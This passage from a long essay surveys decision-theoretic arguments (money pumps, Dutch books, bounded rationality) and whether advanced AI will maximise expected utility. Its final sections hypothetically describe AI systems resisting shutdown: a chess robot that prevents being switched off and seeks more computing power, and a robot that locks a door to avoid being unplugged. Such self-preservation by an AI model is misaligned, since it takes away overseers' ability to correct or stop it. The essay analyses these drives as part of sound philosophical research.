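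The money-pump argument must also not imply that everyone is irrational. Suppose an exploiter offers someone an endless series of trades. Each trade gives her more money, but if she never stops, she must return all of it and pay a penalty. If she simply prefers more money to less, she seems to have a reason to accept every trade, and so to end up paying. Gustafsson replies that if she thinks ahead, she can't be rationally required to accept them all, because she would foresee the penalty and refuse the first. But whenever she stops, she could have had more by accepting another trade. Money-pump arguments must therefore rely only on the claim that it is irrational to pay for what one could have kept for free, and not on the claim that it is always irrational to pass up a certain gain.

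### Buchak's alternative

A critic of independence can also offer a different norm. The philosopher Lara Buchak did so in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her theory, an agent has credences, utilities and also an attitude to risk, which is a function r from probabilities to weights with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If we order the outcomes of a gamble from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, its risk-weighted expected utility is

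REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(chance of getting at least xᵢ) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

where i runs from 2 to n. The agent starts with the utility she is sure to get and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this equals expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p, she gives possible improvements less weight than their probability and is more cautious.

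To see how this permits the Allais choices, suppose that utility equals money and r(p) = p^1.2:

| | Risk-weighted expected utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9880 × 2,400 + 0.2644 × 100 = 2,398 | 2,409 |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| C | 0.2644 × 2,500 = 661 | 825 |
| D | 0.2740 × 2,400 = 658 | 816 |

With these weights she prefers B to A and C to D. The formula resembles the later version of prospect theory and permits these choices for the same reason, but Buchak offers it as a norm. In her view, the weights express how far a person is willing to risk a worse outcome for the chance of a better one, not misjudged probabilities, and that willingness is up to the person, just as utilities are.

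The sequential pump applies to this agent. She values a 33-in-34 chance of 2,500 at 2,412, so she would accept it in exchange for a certain 2,400. If she holds B and expects that offer, she will pay a pound to prevent it, because she would accept it and so turn B into A. She is in effect paying not to learn, before she chooses, whether the ticket is one of 34–99. An expected utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse such free information. Buchak accepts that refusing it is sometimes rational, which many people will find harder to believe than the independence axiom.

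Another difficulty is that the agent's choices depend on which bets she considers together. She values an even chance of losing 100 or winning 125 at −100 + 0.435 × 225, or about −2, so she refuses it. She values two such independent bets together at −200 + (0.708 + 0.189) × 225, or about +2, so she accepts them as a package. If she considers them one at a time, she refuses both and misses a package she prefers to nothing. Buchak can reply that the agent should consider her decisions together, but a person makes thousands of decisions and cannot foresee most of them.

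In 2017 the philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a related problem. Buchak's formula properly applies to gambles over whole lives, but winning 2,400 pounds leaves much about the winner's life uncertain. Thoma and Weisberg argued that once we include this background uncertainty, it is doubtful that her theory still supports the Allais choices, which are one of the main reasons for adopting it.

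### Must an agent be able to compare everything?

The mathematician Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. He thought several of them described people inaccurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a norm. A person choosing between a career as a doctor and one as a musician may find neither better, and an extra $100 a year for the doctor may not change that. If she were indifferent, the extra money would settle the matter, so she has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. We can represent her with several utility functions instead of one, for example one that gives more weight to security and another that gives more to creativity. She prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility on all of them.

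Completeness does not require her to have considered every possible pair of options. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without having stored all the sums. This answers the complaint that nobody has time to form so many opinions. But someone who has compared the two careers carefully and still can't rank them lacks that disposition, so her preferences are still incomplete.

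Gaps in her preferences seem to expose her to a money pump. Let A be the doctor's career, A+ the same career with an extra $100 a year, and B the musician's career. She starts with A+. She does not prefer it to B, so her preferences permit her to swap A+ for B. They also permit her to swap B for A. She has then given up $100 a year for nothing. But her preferences did not require either swap, and if she thinks ahead she can refuse to give up A+. Giving it up might leave her with A, which is worse, and can't lead to anything she prefers to A+.

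Gustafsson uses this caution against her. She now holds A, and an exploiter announces four steps:

1. She can pay $1 to keep A and stop.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $2 to keep A and stop.
3. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no charge and stop.
4. If she refuses, she can keep A, or swap it for B and pay $1.

At the last step she might pay $1 for B or keep A for nothing, because a dollar's difference doesn't make her prefer either one. So if she refuses B at the third step, she risks paying $1 for it later, with no chance of an outcome she prefers to getting B for free. If she is cautious, she would take B. At the second step she would then be choosing between B and keeping A for $2, and might do either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying $2 to keep A, with no chance of an outcome she prefers to keeping it for $1. So she accepts the first offer and pays $1, although she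 could have kept A for nothing.

She can escape if she never chooses an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, she will not accept A after giving up A+ for B. In the four-step case, she will not pay $1 for B after refusing it for free, or pay $2 to keep A after refusing to pay $1. She can therefore safely refuse the first offer. Sami Petersen worked out a general rule of this kind in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), and argued that agents who follow it can have incomplete preferences without ever carrying out a plan worse than another they could have chosen.

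Gustafsson considers a similar policy of keeping to a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. He objects that if an agent does not prefer A to B minus $1, it is hard to see why choosing B minus $1 at the last step would be irrational. Perhaps it wouldn't be, but to avoid the pump she only needs to follow the rule and know that she will. Petersen's agent never has to turn down something she prefers, as the professor must in order to keep A. Petersen's reply is therefore much more convincing than resolute choice is in the professor's case, and the argument for completeness is correspondingly weaker than the one against cycles. However, the rule requires the agent to remember past options. Someone who once gave up A+ for B must now refuse A, while someone with the same preferences who never had A+ may accept it.

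### What people say on reflection

Savage himself made the Allais choices when he first saw the problem. After thinking it through, he reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If most people did the same, defenders of independence could claim that violations are slips that people would want to correct. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this by presenting 29 people with arguments about the sure-thing principle, and found that violations persisted. The choices were hypothetical and the sample was small, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the economists Humphrey and Kruse got similar results in 2024 and 2025 in work that met more modern standards.

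Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the axioms. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules, including transitivity and independence, using coloured circles to stand for lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it determine a choice for them or to choose for themselves. About 85% accepted the typical rule, and only about 10% accepted its opposite, such as a rule that if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you should get Z rather than X. Participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted a rule violated it about as often as those who hadn't.

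The researchers then showed each person the conflicts between the rules she had accepted and her own choices. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither:

| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online study | 31% | 24% | 40% |
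| Opposite of independence, online study | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the remaining cases, most people changed something but were still inconsistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes that people recognised and corrected. For independence, the last two rows are evidence against this. In the online study of 500 people, those who had accepted the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit it just as often as others changed theirs to fit independence. Some people apparently adjust their choices to any rule they have accepted, sensible or not. Also, people with above-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about as likely to drop independence as to change their choices.

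Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data for each rule separately and accounted for the same person often appearing several times. People changed their choices to fit a rule significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter differs from the independence axiom. It says that someone who picks X from a set of three options should also pick X from a pair that includes it. The researchers confirmed the result for this rule with 451 new participants, though the effects were smaller. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of more complicated rules even after an explanation, so the reanalysis doesn't show that people understand the independence axiom and reject it.

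Herweg and colleagues suspected that the absurd opposite rules had made the standard ones look better, so they left the opposite rules out. They also displayed the lotteries so that participants could compare what each would pay in the same event, and let people reconsider all their choices. The study covered transitivity and three other rules, including one that forbids the Allais pattern. In one problem, both lotteries offered a 20% chance of the €30 top prize, but one was better because it gave a higher chance of winning something. The better lottery paid nothing in the event where the other paid €30, so someone who wants to avoid regret might deliberately choose the worse one. Among violations that the researchers could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and ended up rejecting the rule. The researchers had picked problems that give people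 a motive to violate the rules, so deliberate violations are probably less common elsewhere.

Accepting a rule in the abstract is weak evidence that it is correct, because people may not see what it forbids. When someone discovers that her choice breaks a rule she accepted, either the rule or the choice could be mistaken, and changing the choice shows only that she trusts the rule more. Standing by the choice doesn't make it rational either. Still, defenders often say that any reasonable person who understood the axioms would accept them, and these experiments give that claim little support in the case of independence. Neither Nielsen and Rehbeck nor Herweg and colleagues showed people the money pumps along with the rules, so we don't know how many would change their minds after seeing what their preferences could cost them.

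## Should a reasoner with limits try to be Bayesian?

Money pumps are arguments about preferences. Two similar arguments are meant to show that credences ought to be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. No person or computer can fully meet this standard, so we also need to know whether an agent with limited information, time and computing power should aim for it.

### The case for coherent credences

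Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. If a credence is the price she considers fair for a bet that pays $1, she will pay 60 cents for a bet on rain and 60 cents for a bet on no rain. She spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti later proved that credences allow a Dutch book exactly when they are incoherent.

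She could avoid the loss by refusing to bet. Defenders reply that the bets only expose an inconsistency she already has, because together they guarantee her $1 and she values them at $1.20. This reply assumes that two bets are worth the sum of what each is worth alone, which a critic of the laws of probability may well deny.

The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to Bayesian updating. Suppose her credence that the barometer will fall is 0.5, and her credence in rain given a fall is 0.8, but she plans to have a credence of only 0.6 in rain if the barometer falls. She will pay 80 cents for a $1 bet on rain that is refundable if the barometer doesn't fall. If it falls, she will sell the bet back for 60 cents. She will also pay 10 cents for a bet that pays 20 cents if the barometer falls. She ends up 10 cents poorer whether or not the barometer falls.

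The accuracy argument does not rely on bets. We can measure the inaccuracy of a credence by its squared distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain have a total inaccuracy of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 total 0.50 either way, so they are certain to be more accurate. As Konek explains in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are more accurate however things turn out, while coherent credences never have an alternative that is more accurate in every case.

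The result depends on how we measure inaccuracy. If we added up plain distances instead of squared ones, 0.6 and 0.6 would score 1 in either case, and no other pair would do better in both. Defenders reject this measure because it rewards exaggeration. Someone with a credence of 0.7 would expect to score better with a credence of 1. This is a good reason, but it already assumes that a credence of 0.7 can be the right one to have.

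Both arguments concern only how credences fit together. A conspiracy theorist can have perfectly coherent credences.

### Unknown probabilities

The Dutch book argument assumes that an agent has a single price for each bet, at which she would either buy or sell it. Someone unsure of the probabilities can lack such prices and still be safe from a Dutch book. For example, she might pay at most 30 cents for a $1 bet on rain and sell one for no less than 70 cents, and use the same prices for a bet on no rain.

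The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave a decision rule for such agents. The agent has a set C of probability functions instead of one, and values each act f by its lowest expected utility:

V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

In Ellsberg's problem, most people avoid the second urn, whose mix of red and green balls is unknown. Suppose the agent thinks that between 30% and 70% of its balls are red, and that the prize has a utility of 1. A bet on red from that urn is worth 0.3 to her, because as few as 30% of the balls might be red. A bet on green is also worth 0.3, because as few as 30% might be green. Either bet on the first urn, which is half red and half green, is worth 0.5, so the rule permits the usual choices.

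Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms that keep completeness, transitivity and continuity but weaken independence. Under the weaker version, mixing two acts with the same third act must preserve their order only if the third act has the same value in every state. They also assumed uncertainty aversion, meaning that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either.

The rule doesn't determine which probabilities belong in C. If an agent who knows nothing about the second urn includes the possibility that it has no red balls, a bet on red is worth nothing to her, and she would rather have a known one-in-a-thousand chance of winning. This extreme caution comes from the choice of C rather than from evidence.

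A more serious objection is that the rule can make an agent pay to avoid free information. Suppose she can choose between $4 for certain and a bet that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads, and that her utility equals the money she gets. The bet is worth $5 to her, so she takes it. Now suppose that before she chooses, someone will toss the coin, draw a ball from the second urn, and tell her only whether the results "match", meaning heads with red or tails with green. If they match, the probability of heads equals the proportion of red balls, and if they don't, it equals the proportion of green balls. Either proportion could be as low as 30%, so whichever message she hears, she will value the bet at $3 and take the $4. She can foresee this, so she would pay up to $1 not to hear the message.

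The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that the problem disappears if C has a certain structure. But that structure depends on what the agent expects to learn, and her actual uncertainty may not have it. She could instead keep the set of probability functions and drop the maxmin rule. She would then prefer one act to another only if it had higher expected utility under every function in C, which would give her incomplete preferences like those of the person choosing between medicine and music. So the objection counts against the maxmin rule much more than against having no single credence.

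### When every hypothesis is false

Bayesian updating moves credence among the hypotheses an agent already considers. If none of them is true, her model is misspecified, and more evidence can make her more confident in a falsehood.

Suppose a coin is fair, but a gambler considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 70% of the time, and starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds in favour of 40% are

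(0.4/0.7)⁵⁰ × (0.6/0.3)⁵⁰ ≈ 794 to 1

so her credence in that hypothesis is 99.9%. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the odds are about 10²⁹ to 1. She will pay almost 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 on tails, and will lose nearly 10 cents on average every time she does so. Further tosses will only make her surer.

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that, under fairly general conditions, credence concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. The distance of a hypothesis q from the true probabilities p is

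D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

which is 0.020 for the 40% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 70% one. If two hypotheses are equally close, credence need not settle at all. A gambler who considers only 40% and 60% will, after 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, be more than 99% sure of one of them about 70% of the time, and later luck can make her just as sure of the other.

She could protect herself by giving some credence to a fair coin. Even a credence of one in a million would let that hypothesis overtake the others within about 700 tosses. But she can only do this for hypotheses she has thought of. She might also notice that 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is more than six standard deviations above the 400 she expected. Statisticians often make such checks, and Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defended them in 2013 as part of good Bayesian practice. But Bayes's rule does not require or even permit her to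 respond by looking for new hypotheses, since she gave the old ones a total credence of 1.

Savage's restriction of his theory to small worlds partly answers this difficulty. Without it, a person would have to choose a single plan for her whole life, covering everything that might happen, which Savage considered ridiculous. In a small world, she groups the possibilities into a few that matter for the decision. To decide whether to take an umbrella, she distinguishes rain from no rain and ignores whether her bus will be late. An outcome such as "a dry walk" is then itself a gamble, because how good it turns out to be depends on the things she has left out.

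Savage saw that a small world could satisfy all his axioms and still yield different probabilities from a more detailed description of the same problem. He thought this unlikely in practice but admitted he had no usable test for it. The agent must therefore judge without help from the theory whether her small world is good enough. That judgment is easy for a card game and very hard for a decision about a new technology.

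### Uncertainty about logic

An agent can also be uncertain about what follows from things she already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. She could find out just by calculating, but a perfect Bayesian must already assign this a probability of 0 or 1. The laws of probability don't allow a claim to be less probable than one that implies it, so someone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of every theorem that follows from them, including whether this digit is a 7. No computer could meet this requirement either. According to *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments*, a forum post, no computable function assigns probability 1 to everything logic can prove and 0 to everything it can refute.

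A bookmaker who knows the digit can make a Dutch book against a reasoner who gives it a 10% chance of being a 7, but only because he has done a calculation that she hasn't. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no bookmaker with limited computing power can exploit her indefinitely.

"Logical Induction" treats credences as prices on a stock market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and its price each day is the agent's credence in the claim. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares that a computer can calculate in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Possible profits and losses are counted across every outcome that the proofs have not yet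 ruled out.

This rules out, for example, an agent who keeps the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for ever larger n. A trader could sell her one share in each such claim. He would have to pay out a dollar on about one share in ten, so he would make 40 cents per share on average, and his total profit would grow without limit. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits. Similar trades force the agent to notice when two claims can't both be true, even before she can settle either of them, and to become coherent in the limit.

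Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion, so it can be met. They also list the algorithm's drawbacks: it uses computing power inefficiently, doesn't decide what to think about, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory doesn't estimate how much computation a given task needs. So logical induction is strong evidence that good reasoning doesn't require knowing every theorem, but it gives hardly any guidance on what to believe now.

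### How hard is Bayesian inference?

Even an agent with the right hypotheses and no doubts about logic may be unable to apply Bayes's rule. A hundred yes-or-no claims have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and in general the agent needs a probability for each one. Bayesian networks reduce the number of probabilities needed by recording only which claims depend directly on which others. If the connections form a tree, a computer can update quickly.

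In other networks, exact inference often can't be done quickly. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every network would also provide a fast way to solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard too. Unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, no fast method can guarantee an error below 50 percentage points for every network and every piece of evidence. Always answering "50%" already guarantees an error of at most 50 points.

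The difficulty comes from the evidence. Without any, an agent can estimate an event's probability by imagining 10,000 cases and counting how many contain the event, and she will usually be within one percentage point. To estimate the probability given some evidence, she has to discard every case that doesn't fit the evidence. If the evidence had a prior probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, she would keep about one case in a trillion. Cleverer methods discard fewer cases, but if Dagum and Luby's assumption is correct, none can work quickly on every problem.

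Even recognising a Dutch book can be NP-hard. A comment on the forum post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* gives a short proof. Take n claims, each of the form "p and not q and r", and offer a bet on each that costs $1 and pays $(n + 1) if the claim is true. Someone who buys every bet makes a profit if at least one claim is true and loses $n if none is. To know whether she is certain to profit, she must work out whether the claims cover every possibility, which is an NP-hard problem.

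All these results concern the worst case. Many useful inferences are easy, and the results don't show that the ones people or computers actually need are hard. But they rule out "be approximately Bayesian" as general advice, because no single fast method follows it on every problem. Good advice has to depend on the problems an agent faces and the machine it runs on.

### The best program for a machine

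Russell and Subramanian, two computer scientists, made this dependence part of their definition of rationality. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that a chess program which always finds the best move is useless if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. They call an agent bounded-optimal if it runs the program

l* = the l in L(M) that maximises V(l, M, E)

where M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, E is the set of environments it might face, and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l in them. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many chess programs, and at least one of them gets the best results under tournament conditions. Unlike perfect rationality, then, the standard is one that some program can meet.

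Their main example is a machine that reads addresses and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has a quick method, which takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one, which takes 6 seconds and is right 90% of the time. If the next letter always arrives after 10 seconds, the machine should use the slow method alone. If it always arrives after 5, it should use the quick one. If it is equally likely to arrive at any time from 0 to 10 seconds, the best program runs both:

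| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Slow only | 0.4 × 90% = 36% |
| Quick only | 0.9 × 60% = 54% |
| Quick, then slow | 0.6 × 60% + 0.3 × 90% = 63% |

The machine's designer has worked out once, for all letters, how long the machine should think about each one. This avoids the regress of deliberating about how much to deliberate. Resource-rational accounts of people use much the same idea.

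The designer still has to find the best program, which is usually far harder than sorting letters, and needs to know how likely the various environments are. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine. This makes the design problem easier, but the designer also has limits, and the theory does not cover how she should reason within them.

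### Learning which hypotheses to trust

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, instead ask how an agent should learn from a long series of decisions. They imagine a choice between a guaranteed payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Bayesian decision theory recommends only calculating the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. Yet it seems clear that someone who can't predict the digit should take the 0.6.

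In their theory, a hypothesis recommends an option in each decision and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. It is rational if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation. The agent can go on rejecting it only if its record, the sum of (reward − promise) over the tests, falls without limit.

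Suppose that in every round the agent chooses between a certain payment, which varies, and a reward that depends on a new, remote digit of π and averages 0.5. One hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.8. The average reward in its tests is 0.3 less than that, so the agent can ignore it. Another recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The average reward in its tests is 0.01 more than that, so the agent must eventually expect at least 0.49 in every round. A third recommends the certain payment and promises that amount, so the agent must eventually expect at least that too. Because the agent's estimates can't stay above its rewards, it has to learn to take the digit when the certain payment is clearly below 0.5 and the payment when it is clearly above.

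Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent using an auction. Hypotheses bid by promising rewards. The highest bidder determines the choice, pays the amount it promised, and keeps the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, though each gets a small allowance so that it can bid again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

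The theory also covers cases where the environment predicts the agent's choice. Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed 0.5 or a second option, which pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the 0.5 and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything its program would do, and always chose the better option, would contradict itself, because whichever option it knew it would take, the other would be better. The agent in the theory learns from its rewards that the second option pays nothing when chosen, and settles on the 0.5.

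These guarantees hold only in the limit. A rational agent in this sense may bet foolishly on the first million digits, and the theory doesn't give the odds at which someone should bet on a particular unproved conjecture. Oesterheld and colleagues think that no theory could give such odds for every problem. Their agent also considers only the reward from its current decision, so the theory would need to be extended to cover investments that pay off later.

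### Does coming closer to the ideal help?

Many Bayesians say that people should come as close to coherence as they can. The philosopher Julia Staffel defended a precise version of this in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). If someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain lowers both to 0.55, her sure loss falls from 20 cents to 10, and her inaccuracy falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whatever the weather. Staffel claims that, in general, moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences makes an agent less exploitable, and more accurate whatever the facts are.

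Correcting only some departures from the Bayesian ideal may do harm. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if one condition for an ideal result can't be met, it may be best to violate the others as well. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (Daoust 2024) applies this to credences. It illustrates the general problem with a party that would ideally have 100 guests and cake for 100. If nobody comes, baking the cake anyway would be a bad idea.

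Biases can interact in the same way, so correcting one can make an answer worse. Benjamin's estimates imply a typical answer of 61% to the cab problem, where the correct answer is 41%. If someone learned to give the witness full weight but still neglected the base rate, her answer would rise to 65%.

This example doesn't refute Staffel, because she measures closeness by the distance between credences and not by the number of rules an agent obeys. Konek's objection does apply to her measure. He discusses a man who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads but has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Moving there would make him more accurate for certain and would protect him from Dutch books. But suppose he uses his credence in heads to choose between these options:

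| | Heads | Tails | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

With a credence of 0.2 in heads, he chooses G, which is right. With a credence of 0.5, he values F at 3.5 and G at 2.5, so he chooses F and loses 0.8 in expected utility. He should have kept his credence in heads at 0.2 and raised his credence in tails to 0.8.

Staffel replies to worries of this kind, in a passage Konek quotes from her book, that she is offering a way to evaluate credences, not instructions for changing them. What someone should do also depends on their evidence and on whether the improvement is worth the effort. According to Daoust, Staffel also accepts that approximation can backfire if an agent has several conflicting ideals. This answers the objection, but it makes the claim much weaker than the advice to become as coherent as possible. Konek wants to keep Staffel's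 general strategy. He argues that resistance to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action, and that with better measures, some way of approaching coherence is still certain to improve both accuracy and choices.

A reasoner with limits might not be able to find that way, because even checking whether a large set of credences is coherent is NP-hard in general, so finding the nearest coherent set is at least as hard. She can still fix the inconsistencies she notices. The man with the coin, for example, should ask which of his two credences his evidence supports and change the other.

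## Will advanced AI systems maximise expected utility?

Developers can change how an AI system makes decisions, and they can put far more work into removing its inconsistencies than a person can put into removing her own. Some AI researchers therefore expect advanced systems to act as expected utility maximisers, even if nobody designs them to. They call a system advanced if it is at least roughly as good as people at most intellectual work. They use money pumps to predict what such systems will do, whereas philosophers mostly use them to argue about what agents ought to prefer.

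### The argument in steps

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions. He had given an early version of the argument in 2007, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it on Arbital. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, separates its premises, roughly as follows:

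1. If an agent violates the axioms of expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will not accept such trades. Developers and competition will make these systems competent, and accepting a guaranteed loss is incompetent.
3. So advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms.
4. An agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility.
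5. So advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility.

Bales adds that the conclusion is useful only if it helps us predict what the systems will do. Omohundro thought it did. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published by his organisation Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a robot whose utility depends only on how many games of chess it wins against good players. The robot can't win any games after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power.

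### Does avoiding exploitation require the axioms?

In a 2007 paper, Omohundro claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* that the derivation leaves out the axioms of completeness and continuity. An agent that can't rank two careers need not have cyclic preferences, but no single utility function can represent them. Thornley checked the other theorems that people cite for step 1 and found that none establishes it.

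The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest. Suppose one policy gives a utility of 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, a second gives 0 and 10, and a third gives 4 either way. Neither of the first two is better than the third in both cases, but tossing a coin between them gives an expected utility of 5 whatever the weather. The third policy also fails to maximise expected utility for any probability of rain, since one of the others always has an expected utility of at least 5. Under the theorem, any policy with one of these defects also has the other. But the example assumes a utility for every result, and the theorem likewise assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences.

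The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied to Thornley that nobody lists every condition when describing a theorem in plain English. He also offered a small theorem of his own, showing that an agent has no cycles in its preferences if it can put a price on every swap and nobody can pump money from it. Thornley answered that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics but not about whether anyone had made a serious error. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely and argues that it is false in general.

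Yudkowsky acknowledges that his examples are intuitive arguments, not proofs, and relies instead on the number of different theorems that lead to expected utility. But the theorems about preferences all assume completeness, so they aren't independent, and no number of them can support that assumption. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume it too. An agent that follows Petersen's rule about options it has already turned down can avoid exploitation without complete preferences.

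Bales is more sympathetic to the money pump for completeness, at least as a way to predict behaviour, and considers continuity the clearest gap in the argument. He imagines an AI system that assigns infinite disvalue to infinitely many people suffering. It would pay a fixed price to remove any risk of this, however small. As in the candy-bar case, this violates continuity without exposing the system to a certain loss, and it isn't obvious that developers would regard it as a fault.

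### Would capable systems avoid exploitation?

Competition has not removed exploitable preferences from companies. Suppose that on a three-member board, Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many successful boards vote by majority anyway, presumably because these cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has other advantages. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. An intelligent agent may notice more differences between its options, which gives it more opportunities to be inconsistent.

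The axioms offer only narrow protection against exploitation. To run a money pump, someone has to know the system's preferences, control the things it wants and be willing to exploit it. Someone could instead lie to the system, threaten it or trade on better information, all of which also work against a perfect expected utility maximiser. Developers might protect a system better by teaching it more about finance than by removing every cycle from its preferences. Exact maximisation is also too hard to compute in complicated problems.

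Yudkowsky accepts the point about computation but thinks it may not matter to us. If an AI system is much more intelligent than people, we may be unable to see its remaining inconsistencies, so it will look coherent to us. This is a fair reply if the question is whether people could run a money pump against it. But we could fail to spot a system's inconsistencies and still be unable to predict its choices.

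Bales concludes that full immunity to exploitation probably isn't worth what it would take to achieve. He still expects development to push systems towards maximising expected utility, especially in common situations where someone might exploit them. The considerations on both sides support this weaker claim, but it gives little reason to expect consistency in the rare or unfamiliar situations that people often worry about.

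### A robot that only twitches

Even if the argument were sound, it might predict nothing. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argues that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Imagine a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let a history h be the full sequence of what it observes and does, and define

U(h) = 1 if the robot twitched at every step while it was running, and 0 otherwise

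Twitching is certain to give the robot a utility of 1, the highest possible, so the robot is a perfect expected utility maximiser. We can describe any other agent as a maximiser in the same way, by assigning a utility of 1 to the histories in which it does what it actually does. This works even for Gustafsson's professor, who paid $60 to get back the contract she started with. She may have valued contract C most at the first trade, B at the second and A at the third.

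This robot is very different from one that wants to twitch as often as possible. Suppose that each could twitch up to 100 times, but that there is an even chance that someone will unplug it after the tenth twitch. It could prevent this by using one turn to lock the door:

| Utility function | Keep twitching | Lock the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if it only ever twitches, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of twitches | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 | 99 |

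Both robots maximise expected utility, but only the second has a reason to resist being unplugged. The axioms allow either utility function because von Neumann and Morgenstern's outcomes can be whole histories. We could rule out the first robot's utility function by requiring utility to depend only on the final state of the world. The professor's trades would then count as a violation again, since they end with the same contract and $60 less. But this requirement is too strict for many agents we would like to build, such as an honest assistant, which cares about how it gets a result as well as the result itself.

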